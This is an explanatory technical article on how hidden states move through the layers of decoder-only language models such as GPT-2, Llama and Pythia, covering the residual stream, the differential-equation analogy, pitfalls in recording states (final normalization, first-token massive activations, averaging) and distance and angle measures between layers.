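# How hidden states move through the layers of decoder-only language models, measured by PCA and layer-to-layer distance

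## What a hidden-state trajectory is

A decoder-only language model, such as GPT-2, Llama, Gemma or Qwen, is a neural network that takes text and computes the probability that each entry in a fixed vocabulary comes next. The model represents each piece of the text as a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes that vector through a stack of layers, each of which changes it. A hidden state is the vector for one position in the text after a given layer. The hidden states for one position, ordered from the first layer to the last, form a path through a space with as many dimensions as the vector has numbers. Researchers call this path a trajectory. They draw it with principal component analysis (PCA), which projects the points onto the few directions in which they vary most, and they measure the distance between the hidden states of consecutive layers.

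### From text to next-token probabilities

A tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and an embedding matrix supplies a starting vector for each. The model must encode word order separately because attention, the mechanism that connects the tokens, does not account for word order by itself. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo, 2025) explains that GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to the token's embedding, whereas Llama leaves the embedding unchanged and encodes position inside the attention computation. The starting point of a token's trajectory therefore depends on the token's position in GPT-2 but not in Llama.

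The vectors then pass through the transformer layers, called blocks, each of which has two sublayers. The attention sublayer brings information into each position from earlier positions. It computes weights over the current position and all earlier ones, and takes a weighted sum of vectors derived from their hidden states. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) sublayer is a small feed-forward network that processes each position separately.

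Each sublayer adds its output to the hidden state rather than replacing it. At any depth, the hidden state is therefore the original embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. Whatever a layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it.

Most current models normalize the input of each sublayer, which means that they rescale it to a standard size, but leave the residual stream itself unnormalized. Engineers call this design pre-norm. The original transformer applied the normalization after each sublayer instead. For one pre-norm block, the formula in *A multilevel approach to accelerate the training of Transformers* (2025) comes to this:

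a_l = Attention_l(Norm(h_(l-1)))

m_l = MLP_l(Norm(h_(l-1) + a_l))

h_l = h_(l-1) + a_l + m_l

Here h_(l-1) is the state that enters block l and h_l is the state that leaves it. The MLP works on a state to which the attention output already belongs, so the two contributions are not independent. With f_l as a name for everything that the block adds, the three lines shrink to one:

h_l = h_(l-1) + f_l(h_(l-1))

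After the last block, number L, the model normalizes the state once more (the final norm) and multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix to get one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities. Shibata, Yano and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Final Layer Hidden State Jumps in Transformer Pretraining*, write this as p = softmax(W · RMSNorm(h_L)), where W is the unembedding matrix and RMSNorm is a common form of normalization.

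### One token through twelve layers

GPT-2 Small has 12 blocks, and each of its hidden states has 768 numbers. The prompt "The capital of France is" has five tokens, and we can follow the last one, "is", through the blocks.

Its first state, h_0, is the embedding of "is" plus the vector for the fifth position. This state contains no information about France, so it would be the same in "The capital of Italy is". The first block computes attention over the h_0 vectors of all five positions, adds the output for the fifth position to the state of "is", then adds the MLP output to give h_1. The second block does the same with the h_1 vectors. The twelfth block produces h_12, which the final norm and the unembedding turn into probabilities. If the model has learned the fact, "Paris" gets a high probability.

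The trajectory of "is" thus has 13 states, h_0 to h_12, and 12 steps between them. The update is the vector that a block adds, h_l minus h_(l-1), and the displacement is the length of that vector. The path can turn at each of the eleven states between the first and the last. Pandey, Singh and Mahdid (2026), in *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers*, also count L + 1 states for a model with L layers, with the embedding as the origin of the path. Plots usually connect consecutive recorded states with straight lines. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats the trajectory as a chain of straight segments, one for each update.

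The path starts at a state that identifies the current token and ends at one that predicts the next. Elhage and colleagues consider a model with no blocks, in which the embedding goes directly to the unembedding. Such a model can predict the next token only from the current one, as "Obama" follows from "Barack". The blocks have to bring in information from the rest of the text and turn the first kind of state into the second. *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift* (2026) traces this change in Gemma-2-2B by applying the unembedding to intermediate states, a technique known as the logit lens. States from layers 0 to 6 mostly decode to the input token and states from layers 21 to 26 mostly decode to the next one, with the transition around layer 17. The early result is unsurprising because Gemma uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. The late transition shows that much of the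 path can lie close to the input token by this measure.

The short equation hides something that the example makes plain. "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is" give "is" the same starting point, and the same 12 blocks act on it, yet the two paths separate. The difference comes entirely from another position. For position i the full equation is

h_l(i) = h_(l-1)(i) + f_l(h_(l-1)(1), ..., h_(l-1)(i))

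so the update depends on the states of all positions up to and including i. Aubry, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Block Coupling and its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs*, therefore describe transformers as coupled systems, in which the trajectories of the tokens depend on one another. The dependence runs one way. Later tokens never affect earlier ones, so adding "Paris" to the prompt leaves the first five trajectories as they were. Only the first token, which has nothing before it, has a path that its own state determines.

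For all other tokens, the state after block 6 does not by itself determine the state after block 7. Two tokens with the same state at one layer can have different states at the next, because the states at earlier positions differ. *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers* (2026) therefore defines the state at a layer as the matrix of all positions up to the target. In the example, that matrix has 5 × 768 = 3,840 numbers, of which the trajectory of "is" contains 768.

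### Movement across layers and movement across tokens

The word "trajectory" has a second use in the same literature. Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, distinguish a vertical trajectory, which follows one token through the layers of a single forward pass, from a horizontal one, which stays at a fixed layer and follows the newest token as the model generates text. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, uses the terms layer time and generation time, and points out that each step of generation time contains a full pass through layer time.

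In the example, the horizontal trajectory at layer 12 begins with h_12 of "is". If the model then generates "Paris", the next point is h_12 of "Paris", which exists only after that token has passed through all 12 blocks and traced its own vertical path. The vertical path ends after 12 steps and is deterministic once the weights and text are fixed, while the horizontal path continues as long as the text does and can involve random sampling at every step. Distances also differ in meaning, because the difference between two consecutive vertical states is exactly what one block added to a running sum, and the final states of "is" and "Paris" are not related in this way. A result about one kind of trajectory, such as sensitivity to small disturbances during generation, does not carry over to the other. From here on, "trajectory" means the vertical kind.

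Pandey and colleagues also follow hidden states through the layers, but for most prompts they first average the hidden states of all tokens. When tokens move in opposite directions, their movements cancel in the average, so each step of the averaged path is usually shorter than the individual tokens' average step, and never longer.

### The comparison with a differential equation

Transformers have no built-in time, as Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, acknowledge before they treat the residual stream as a system that evolves over the layers. The justification lies in the form of the update. An ordinary differential equation, dh/dt = F(h, t), specifies how fast and in which direction a point moves, given its position and the time. Computers solve such equations approximately, and the simplest procedure, Euler's method, follows the current velocity in a straight line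 for a short time Δt and then looks up the velocity again:

h(t + Δt) = h(t) + Δt · F(h(t), t)

With Δt = 1 and the block function f_l in place of F, this is the residual update. Chen, Rubanova and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, considered the limit as a network gets more layers and takes smaller steps. The result is a model with no separate layers, whose hidden state follows a continuous curve that a numerical solver computes. Researchers still apply this idea to transformers. *A multilevel approach to accelerate the training of Transformers* treats a shallower network as a coarser discretization of the same equation. *Dynamic System Inspired Continuous Large Language Model for AI4Science Tasks* (2026) starts from a pretrained model, replaces each single step with a more elaborate one that evaluates the sublayer at intermediate states, and then trains the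 model further to adapt its weights to the new procedure.

However, the form of the equation does little to prove that a network corresponds to Euler's method, because any list of vectors fits it: each vector equals the one before it plus the difference between them. *Continuous-in-Depth Neural Networks* (2020) sets a stricter standard, under which a residual network that corresponds to Euler's method should behave like a numerical integrator. This requires small steps and similar neighbouring updates.

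Small steps alone do not make a trajectory smooth. In *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, the layers converge to a differential equation when each update shrinks in proportion to 1/L as the number of layers L grows. *Clustering in Deep Stochastic Transformers* (2026) contrasts this with networks with random weights, where updates shrink only as 1/√L. The steps still approach zero, but the limit is a random process. For example, suppose 100 layers each add a step of length 0.1 in an independent random direction. The path is 10 units long and typically ends about 1 unit from its start. With 400 layers and steps of 0.05, the net distance is still about 1, but the path is 20 units long, so it is more jagged even though each step is shorter.

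*Do Residual Neural Networks discretize Neural Ordinary Differential Equations?* (Sander, Ablin and Peyré, 2022) proves that the gap between a residual network with N layers and a corresponding differential equation is at most a constant times C_N/N, where C_N measures how fast the velocity changes along the path. If each layer differs from its neighbour by a fixed amount, C_N grows as fast as N, so the gap may not shrink as layers are added. In one of the paper's examples, the layer weights alternate between +1 and −1, and each layer adds the square of its weight divided by N, so the network moves from 0 to 1. A differential equation that interpolates between the weights has to pass through 0 on the way from +1 to −1, so the squares average one third and the solution ends at 1/3, however many layers the network has. All the network's updates in this example are equal, so even a perfectly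 regular path does not show that the layers vary smoothly. The paper also proves that gradient descent keeps layers similar if they are linear, start out similar and begin training with a small loss. Transformer blocks are far from linear, so this theorem does not cover them.

The comparison with a differential equation fits a language model even less well. Farid notes that a language model takes only between 6 and about 100 steps and has separate weights for each block, so concepts that depend on long-run behaviour need versions defined for a finite number of steps. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) add in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* that attention couples the positions. This makes the system closer to a partial differential equation, which describes a whole field of interacting points, than to an equation for a single point. They also measured the angles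 between neighbouring updates in a trained model and found them generally large, which is evidence against a smooth path. The differential equation is best used as a source of questions and measures, with smoothness treated as a hypothesis to test.

### The three-part pattern

Researchers commonly report that the hidden state changes a lot in the first layers, little in each of the middle layers, and sharply again at the end. Liu and colleagues found this pattern when they measured the angle between consecutive states in Pythia, a family of open research models. Shibata and colleagues report slight changes in the middle layers and a "jump" in or near the last layer in a range of open-weight models. Kayal and Dashti (2026), in *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces*, found a related division when they tested how well a single linear map predicts each state from the previous one.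 In Qwen and Llama models, the map fails on the first step, works very well in the middle layers, and loses accuracy on the last step.

Pandey and colleagues name the parts encoding, elaboration and output preparation, and call the structure universal. That claim is stronger than their evidence supports, because they tested three models of at most 1.5 billion parameters, and one figure caption attributes a plotted ratio to "mock data". The names also imply more than distances can establish. Kayal and Dashti observe that measures of size do not show whether a model transforms two inputs in the same way or only by the same amount.

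These measurements are appealing partly because they need no labels. To train a probing classifier, the usual tool for finding out what a layer represents, a researcher must first choose a property, such as part of speech, and collect examples of it. Measuring the distance between two states requires only the states. The measurements may also help engineers find layers to remove, since a layer that barely changes the state may be unnecessary, and an unusual path may indicate a wrong answer. *Truth as a Trajectory* (2026) uses the sequence of updates to judge a model's answers. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) builds on the same signal but finds that movement alone is not enough to identify the computation.

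Whether the first layers make a large change depends on whether one measures how far the hidden state moves or how much it turns. Fernando and Guitchounts recorded the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B at the last token of each text. They measured the distance between consecutive states and their cosine similarity, which is higher when the angle between them is smaller. The distance stayed roughly constant through the early layers, with no large movement at the start, and rose in the last third of the model. The cosine similarity increased with depth, so the state turned more per step in the early layers than in the later ones. Both results can hold because hidden states in this model get longer with depth, and a step of a given length turns a short vector much more than a long one.

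## Which hidden states are recorded, and how that changes the result

Researchers can apply the same measure to the same model and get different curves because they recorded different vectors. They have to choose where in the block to copy the vector, how to number the layers, which tokens and texts to use, and whether to average before or after measuring. Two common mistakes, treating a normalized vector as the last hidden state and including the first token in an average, can make the results show a large movement that no ordinary token makes in any block.

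### The point of capture and the layer number

Ning and colleagues record vectors at six points in every block: the two normalized inputs to the sublayers, the raw outputs of attention and of the MLP, and the residual stream after each of the two additions. Only the residual-stream vectors lie on the trajectory, because a sublayer output is part of an update to the residual stream. When they projected the sublayer outputs to two dimensions, the attention outputs from the middle blocks occupied one region and the MLP outputs another, in both models they studied. A line through these outputs in order of computation would zigzag between the two regions even if the residual stream moved smoothly.

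The state between attention and the MLP lies on the path, but including it changes the path length. Suppose attention adds a vector of length 5 and the MLP then adds one of length 4 in the opposite direction. The path through the intermediate state is 9 units long, but the block's input and output are only 1 unit apart. If a researcher records only the state after attention, each step combines the MLP update of one block with the attention update of the next, so no step measures the change made by a single block.

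Some models have no intermediate state between the attention and MLP sublayers. Hugging Face's GPT-NeoX documentation lists "parallel" layers as the default for this architecture, which the Pythia models use. In a parallel layer, both sublayers read the state that enters the block, and the model adds their outputs. The state after the whole block is therefore the natural choice for comparing model families.

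Layer numbers can be off by one. The first block outputs h_1, but Ning and colleagues number blocks from zero and call it "block 0". A researcher who records only the blocks' outputs misses h_0, and with it the step from the embedding to h_1. This matters for any claim about large changes in the first layers.

### The final norm

Many researchers get the states from Hugging Face's Transformers library, which returns them as a list when the user sets output_hidden_states. For GPT-2 Small the list has 13 entries. In Hugging Face's *Source code for transformers.modeling_gpt2*, from an older release, the first 12 entries are h_0 to h_11, the states that enter each block. The code applies the final norm to h_12, the state that leaves the twelfth block, before storing it as the last entry, so the list doesn't include the unnormalized h_12. The comments in the code describe the list as the output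 of the embeddings plus the output of each layer, which wrongly implies that the last entry is the unnormalized h_12.

The last recorded state in Pythia can also come after the final norm. *The Depth Flow of Token Representations Is Nonlinear* (Quemy, 2026) analysed 13 states of Pythia-160M and calls the last transition "fused" because it combines the last block with the final norm.

Hugging Face's general documentation gives no single rule for whether the last entry in the list of hidden states is normalized. *Model outputs* warns that this entry does not always match the model's separate last_hidden_state output, since some models normalize or process the state before they return it. *Tracing model intermediate outputs* describes a newer mechanism, in which small functions called hooks collect the output of each block as the model runs. It does not mention the final norm, so it does not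 settle the question for Llama, Qwen or current versions of Pythia. Readers can check a model by multiplying the last entry by the unembedding matrix and comparing the result with the model's logits. If the two agree, the entry is already normalized.

A normalized last entry can distort the last step badly. RMSNorm divides a state x with d coordinates by the root mean square of those coordinates, then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain g_i:

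RMSNorm(x)_i = g_i · x_i / √((x_1² + ... + x_d²) / d)

If all gains equal 1, the result has length √d, whatever the length of x. For a model with 4,096 dimensions, √d is 64. A state of length 300 shrinks to length 64 and keeps its direction, so the recording shows no rotation but a displacement of 300 − 64 = 236 that no block produced.

In a real recording, this error combines with the update of the last block. Suppose the state has length 250 before the last block and 300 after it, and the angle between the two states is 20 degrees. The true displacement is about 107. If the normalized state is recorded as the last state, the measured displacement is about 191, while the angle is still 20 degrees. The error depends on the length of the state relative to √d, so its effect differs between models. A state of length 30 would grow to 64, and one of length 64 would keep its length.

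Measuring angles would avoid the problem if all gains were equal, but training gives each coordinate its own gain. In two dimensions, gains of 1 and 3 turn the vector (1, 1) into a multiple of (1, 3), rotating it by about 27 degrees. The rotation is the same in 4,096 dimensions if half the coordinates have gain 1, the other half have gain 3, and each half holds half of the squared length. GPT-2 and Pythia use LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean of the coordinates and adds a learned bias vector. Both operations can rotate the state even when the gains are equal.

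An existing recording can be only partly repaired. With RMSNorm, dividing each coordinate by its gain restores the direction of the last state but not its length, because every positive multiple of a state gives the same normalized vector.

The final norm also affects measures of how regular a layer is. Quemy fitted an affine map, which is one matrix plus a constant vector, to each transition in Pythia states reduced to 16 dimensions. The map explained 91% of the variance of the second-to-last step but only 66% of the last. A more flexible method, which predicts a step from those of similar states, explained 92% and 96%, respectively. Because the normalization is nonlinear, the affine map's poor fit on the last step does not show that the last block works differently from the others. Quemy therefore also reports results without that step, and a quadratic map still fit better than the affine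 map on all 11 remaining transitions.

Ning and colleagues recorded the hidden states before and after the final norm. They ran LLaMA-7B on 64 passages of 2,048 tokens and a GPT-2 model on 128 passages of 1,024 tokens, all from PG-19, a collection of books published before 1919. They call the second model GPT-2 Large but number its blocks from 0 to 11. GPT-2 Large has 36 blocks and GPT-2 Small has 12, so the GPT-2 results probably come from the small model.

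In both models, the average length of the hidden state grows gradually over the layers, rises steeply in the last block and falls after the final norm. A list like the one from the GPT-2 code contains the state before the last block and the state after the final norm, but not the state between them. A researcher who treats the last entry as h_L would miss the steepest growth in the network and could conclude that the last block shortens the state.

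### The first token

Ning and colleagues excluded the first position from those averages because its hidden state is far longer than any other in the middle of the network. When they averaged hidden-state length at each position over all passages and the middle blocks, both GPT-2 and LLaMA showed a large spike at the first position. They defined the middle blocks, somewhat arbitrarily by their own account, as blocks 2 to 8 in GPT-2 and 6 to 27 in LLaMA.

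Sun, Chen and colleagues had described this phenomenon in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024). Massive activations are a few coordinates with extremely large values. According to Ning and colleagues' summary of that work, the long states emerge after the first few layers, shrink again in the final ones, and act, among other functions, as a bias term, a constant that the model can use regardless of the text.

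In LLaMA, the hidden state at the first position becomes very long in the middle layers mainly because of its position, not because inputs start with a special beginning-of-sequence marker. Ning and colleagues tested this by giving each model every token in its vocabulary, one at a time, as the whole input. The great majority of LLaMA's tokens acquired a very long state in those layers. GPT-2 can detect the first position from its position vector. LLaMA has no such vector, and Ning and colleagues suspect that it has learned a more complicated way to detect the start of the text. One possible cue is that the first token can attend only to itself.

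A single long state can dominate an average. If, at some middle layer, the first state in a 100-token text has length 1,000 and the others have length 10, the first contributes as much to the average as the other 99 together, even if those 99 all point the same way. It also accounts for about 99% of the sum of squared lengths. PCA finds the directions of greatest variance, so its first component will mostly separate the first token from the rest.

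The first token's effect on displacement is more misleading. Suppose that in a 100-token sequence, the first token's state grows from length 10 to 1,000 in one early layer, while each of the other states moves by 2. The average displacement at that layer is about 12, six times that of an ordinary token. The average peaks again when the first token's state shrinks near the end, and it can stay low between the two peaks. The first token alone can therefore produce the three-part pattern that researchers report for models as a whole.

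Short prompts make the problem worse because the first token has a larger share of the average. In the extreme case, when a researcher runs single-token words, perhaps to study their states without context, every token is a first token. In the single-token test, the average state was long throughout the middle layers and short at both ends. In ordinary text, for positions after the first, the length increased gradually and never became as large.

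When researchers exclude the first position, what they remove depends on the tokenizer. If it adds a beginning-of-sequence marker, as in Ning and colleagues' work on LLaMA, they remove only that marker. In GPT-2 without such a marker, they remove the word "The" from "The capital of France is".

Other tokens can also distort a plot. Ning and colleagues found that a few sublayer outputs in LLaMA had such unusual directions that they sometimes squeezed all other points into a small part of the picture. They were using UMAP, a nonlinear projection method, set to compare directions and ignore lengths. They found such outliers in two of the 15 passages they inspected. One passage had a single outlier, on a full stop after a recipe title. The other had 137, all on table-drawing characters and all in the attention output of one block. Ordinary prose would contain few of these characters, so the choice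 of texts can determine whether the outliers appear.

### Averaging over tokens

Even after the first position is removed, averaging the remaining states before measuring understates how far individual states move, because opposite movements cancel. In Quemy's data, the movement shared by all tokens accounts for 76% of the squared step length at the median transition. A path averaged over these tokens would therefore have steps about 87% (√0.76) as long as the root-mean-square step of a single token. The shortening is probably greater for individual hidden states, because Quemy's trajectories are already averages over many contexts.

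To build the trajectories, Quemy ran Pythia-160M on the first 128 tokens of each of 25,000 Wikipedia articles. For each vocabulary token, the trajectory averages, at each layer, the states at every position immediately before that token. With the texts "he walked the dog" and "she fed her dog", the trajectory for "dog" averages the states at "the" and "her". It starts at the mean of the embeddings of "the" and "her" and ends at the mean state from which the model predicts "dog".

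This averaging removes most of the nonlinearity, so a researcher who looked only at the averages could conclude that the layers are almost linear. In the full 768 dimensions, an affine map captures all but about 3% of what is predictable about the steps of the averaged trajectories, and the rest is nonlinear. For individual states, the nonlinear share is about 17%.

Averages over few occurrences are also noisy. Quemy split each token's occurrences into two random halves and compared their averages at the final layer. For tokens with five occurrences, the noise was 40% of the typical distance between different tokens. It fell to 21% for tokens with ten to a hundred occurrences and to 2% for those with more than a thousand. Differences between the paths of two rare words may therefore be due to chance.

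It is safer to measure each token's path and then average the measurements than to average the states first. The median is the preferable average because a single extreme token barely affects it. Ning and colleagues averaged states for a different purpose. Averaging over passages removed the differences between texts and made the effect of position visible, while averaging over positions kept the differences between passages and layers. Both are reasonable ways to simplify a plot, but the plotted points are not states that the model computed for any token.

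### Token position and prompts

Fernando and Guitchounts followed only the last token of each text. This avoids averaging and, in any text longer than one token, the first-token problem, but it makes the results depend heavily on how the texts end. If every prompt ends with a question mark, the study measures only hidden states at question marks. A chat model's prompt usually ends with formatting that marks the start of the answer, so the last token may not be a word from the user's question. When software processes texts of different lengths in one batch, it adds padding tokens to the shorter ones, and the last position may contain one of these.

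In generated text, "the hidden state of a token" can mean the token's own state or the state from which the model predicted it. In the phrase "is Paris", for example, the model predicts "Paris" from the state of "is". A reply in the forum thread *I analyzed hidden-state dynamics across 7 open-weight LLMs* describes a small check on Qwen2.5-0.5B, in which the state that produced a token and the token's own final state had only moderate cosine similarity. Running the model once over the finished text gives both states, each at a known position.

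Quemy repeated the analysis on the Pile, a large mixed collection of texts, and the quadratic map again beat the affine map on all 12 transitions. The choice of texts made more difference to how well tokens keep their relative angles to the average direction across the layers. Quemy's score for this, which has a maximum of 1, was 0.75 on the Wikipedia articles and 0.67 on the Pile.

### A recording protocol

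The following procedure avoids both the final-norm and the first-token errors.

1. Switch off dropout, which randomly sets values to zero during training, and run one forward pass over the complete text. Use a single thread. In *Faster and thread-safe check_model_inputs implementation*, Cyrilvallez (2026) explains that simultaneous threads could corrupt each other's recordings in the Transformers library. The fix dates from February 2026, does not extend to version 4, and does not cover compiled models.
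2. Copy the state that enters the first block and the state that leaves every block. This gives h_0 to h_L, all before the final norm. Store the normalized final state separately.
3. Apply the final norm and the unembedding to h_L and compare the result with the model's logits. If they differ by more than rounding error, the recording is wrong.
4. Exclude the first position and all padding from averages and PCA fits, and plot the first position separately. At each layer, look for other states that are many times longer than the median.
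5. Compute every distance and angle for each token separately, then report the median and the spread.
6. Publish the texts, the chat formatting, the token positions and the numbering of the layers, and say whether the input began with a special marker.

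## Measuring the distance between consecutive layers

A hidden state has a length and a direction, and a block can change both. Some measures of the step between two layers combine the two changes, while others leave out length. The choice of measure can reverse a result, as it did in Fernando and Guitchounts's measurements of Llama 3.1 8B.

### The measures and what they leave out

The length, or norm, of a vector x, written ‖x‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates. The update of block l is u_l = h_l − h_(l−1).

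| Measure | Formula | Unaffected by |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | ‖u_l‖ | the direction of the update and the length of the state |
| Relative displacement | ‖u_l‖ / ‖h_(l−1)‖ | the direction of the update |
| Cosine similarity, cos θ | (h_(l−1) · h_l) / (‖h_(l−1)‖ ‖h_l‖) | the lengths of both states |
| Step angle, θ | arccos of the cosine similarity | the lengths of both states |
| Angular displacement | (1 − cos θ) / 2 | the lengths of both states |
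| Turning angle | arccos of (u_l · u_(l+1)) / (‖u_l‖ ‖u_(l+1)‖) | the lengths of both updates and of the state |
| Path length | ‖u_1‖ + ... + ‖u_L‖ | the order and direction of the steps |

Cosine similarity, step angle and angular displacement contain the same information on different scales. Angular displacement is 0 for a state that keeps its direction, 0.5 for a right angle and 1 for a complete reversal. For small angles it grows with the square of the angle, so doubling the angle makes the displacement about four times as large, and peaks look sharper than they would in degrees. The choice of scale also affects averages. If one token turns by 90° and nine turn by 10°, the mean step angle is 18°, but the mean angular displacement is 0.057, equivalent to an angle of 28°.

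None of these numbers specifies the direction in which the state moves. Two blocks can add updates that have the same length and the same angle to the state but carry entirely different information.

The names also vary between papers. Shibata and colleagues call angular displacement "displacement" and derive from it the jump rate, their score for the change near the last layer. *Truth as a Trajectory* calls displacement "velocity" and path length "arc length". "Curvature" is the most confusing term. Pandey and colleagues use it for the turning angle, which is 0 on a straight path. In *Truth as a Trajectory*, "directional curvature" is the cosine of that angle, which has its maximum of 1 on a straight path, even though the paper describes high values as abrupt changes of direction. A sharper turn therefore raises the first measure and lowers the second, so readers need to check the formulas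 before comparing the two curves.

### Lengthening and rotation

Let r be the length of the state that enters a block and r′ the length of the state that leaves it. The law of cosines gives

displacement² = r² + r′² − 2rr′ cos θ

Adding and subtracting 2rr′ separates the change in length from the change in direction:

displacement² = (r′ − r)² + 2rr′(1 − cos θ)

The term (r′ − r)² is the squared change in length. The rest comes from rotation and equals the squared distance that a state of constant length √(rr′) would move by turning through θ. This part depends on length as well as angle. A 10° turn moves a state of length 10 by 1.7 and a state of length 100 by 17.

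Suppose an early block adds an update of length 5 to a state of length 10, and a late block adds an update of length 20 to a state of length 100. Each update is at right angles to the state it is added to.

| | Early block | Late block |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | 5 | 20 |
| Relative displacement | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Length after the step | 11.2 | 102.0 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.894 | 0.981 |
| Step angle | 26.6° | 11.3° |
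| Angular displacement | 0.053 | 0.0097 |

From the early block to the late one, displacement quadruples, the step angle falls by more than half, and angular displacement falls by more than four fifths. The late block therefore changes the state more when measured by displacement, but less when measured by either of the other two. The measures disagree because the state is already longer when it enters the late block. Lengthening within the blocks contributes little, since rotation accounts for 23.6 of the 25 units of squared displacement in the early block and 396 of the 400 in the late one.

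Real updates need not be at right angles to the state. If c is the cosine of the angle between the update and the state that enters the block, and ρ is the relative displacement, then

r′/r = √(1 + 2ρc + ρ²)

tan θ = ρ√(1 − c²) / (1 + ρc)

With a relative displacement of ρ = 0.3 and an update at right angles to the state (c = 0), the state turns by 16.7° and becomes 4.4% longer. With the same ρ and c = 1, it becomes 30% longer and does not turn. With c = −0.3, it turns by 17.5° but becomes 4.6% shorter. Relative displacement is therefore a poor substitute for the step angle unless c is also known.

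Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, report both ρ and c. They interpret a c near zero as a block writing a new feature, a negative c as it erasing existing features, and a positive c as it strengthening them. They acknowledge that when a block erases or strengthens something and writes something new in the same update, the new part does not show up in the cosine.

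### Why hidden states get longer

Because the sublayers of a pre-norm model read normalized inputs, their outputs have about the same expected length at every depth before training. If they are also unrelated in direction, their squared lengths add up, as in Pythagoras' theorem. With blocks that each add a vector of length s,

‖h_l‖² ≈ ‖h_0‖² + l · s²

so the length grows roughly with the square root of the number of blocks. *Transforming Rank* (2026) confirmed this random-walk growth in GPT-2 Small and Medium with random weights. In the trained versions the state grew faster, with most of the extra growth in the final blocks, and the blocks had become weakly correlated, by 0.18 on average in the small model and 0.15 in the medium one. These measurements come from the MLP sublayers on a single prompt.

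Aubry and colleagues found a similar change across more than 30 models. Before training, the steps along a trajectory were about equally long. After training, most models showed roughly exponential growth, with the hidden state's length ‖h_l‖ increasing by a similar percentage at each layer. To test for this, they took the logarithm of ‖h_l‖/‖h_(l−1)‖ at every layer and divided the variance of these values by their squared mean, which gives zero if the percentage is exactly constant.

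In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 blocks, the states of ordinary tokens lengthen by about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41, almost fivefold in total. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) reports growth factors per layer of 1.111 for GPT-2 Small (4.3 in total over the analysed layers), 1.077 for Gemma-2-2B (1.5 in total) and 1.326 for Qwen3-8B-Base (4.4 in total). The Qwen factor cannot hold throughout the model, because five layers of such growth would already quadruple the length. In some models from EleutherAI, the developer of Pythia, the states get shorter in the later layers.

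Normalization prevents a long state from producing a long update. If all blocks had weights of the same size, the length of an update would have a fixed limit, and the state could grow at most in proportion to the number of blocks. Exponential growth therefore requires later blocks to amplify their inputs more. In GPT-2 XL, when the MLPs of layers 30 to 43 receive random inputs of a fixed size, their outputs still grow by about 4.5% per layer. *LayerRoPE* (2026) reports that the learned gains of the normalization before the MLP also grow with depth, across 16 models of different families. Larger gains give the MLP a larger input, which usually means a longer output.

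One possible reason for this growth is that old information is hard to delete. To remove a vector from the residual stream, a block has to add that vector's exact negative, but the block's normalized input does not contain the length of the stream. Longer updates reduce the relative weight of older content without requiring the block to have access to this length.

Weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training, works against this amplification. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) proves that the average size of the final state's coordinates is at most proportional to (1 + C)^D, where D is the number of blocks and C depends on the strength of the weight decay. This upper limit allows exponential growth but does not show that it happens.

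Csordás and colleagues argue that weight decay keeps models from fully compensating for the growth of the residual stream. In Llama 3.1 70B, on ten school mathematics problems, the hidden state grew quickly in length, while the sublayer outputs grew more slowly. Updates that grow more slowly than the state change its direction less and less. *SiameseNorm* (2026) calls this a dilution of the deeper blocks and contrasts it with post-norm models, which limit the size of the residual stream by normalizing it but train less stably.

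Norm growth also distorts path length. Suppose each of 48 blocks adds an update at right angles to all earlier ones and lengthens the state by 4.5%. Every step then turns the state by the same 17°, but the last 13 steps make up half the path because the state is longer there. The sum of the step angles is also a poor summary of the whole path, since it comes to about 810° while the angle between the first and last states is only 83°.

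### What length means for later blocks

Because RMSNorm removes the length of its input, a block that receives 2h at every position computes almost exactly the same update as one that receives h. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) concludes that the computation in a pre-norm block depends far more on the direction of its input than on its scale. This is the main argument for angle-based measures, which describe the part of the change that the next block responds to.

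A state's length still affects the rest of its trajectory. An update of length 5 at right angles to a state of length 10 turns the state by 26.6°. If the state is twice as long, the block adds the same update but turns the state by only 14.0°, so the next block receives a different direction. Length stops affecting the prediction only after the last block, because the final norm removes it.

A state's length also controls how strongly it responds to the error signal during training, because the gradient that passes back through the normalization is inversely proportional to the state's root mean square. McClendon and colleagues tested this by removing individual large coordinates from the longest state in the text, and the product of gradient size and root mean square stayed between 0.89 and 0.95.

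Length can also help predict whether an answer is right. *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026) compares a score built from Euclidean distances with versions built from cosine similarity. The Euclidean score identified correct answers much better on the Qwen3 reasoning models, but the cosine versions sometimes matched or beat it on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The score combines movement across layers with movement across generated tokens, so the comparison doesn't test layer steps alone, but it does give a reason not to discard length by default.

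### Distances between prompts

Norm growth causes a similar problem when researchers compare different prompts at the same layer. *Metric Choice Determines Semantic Geometry in LLM Hidden States* (ICML 2026) found that the Euclidean distance between prompts generally increased with depth, whether the prompts were meaningful, unrelated to one another or made of random tokens. The study attributes this mainly to norm growth shared by all the states. Differences in topic and meaning became visible with centred cosine distance, which subtracts an average state before comparing directions.

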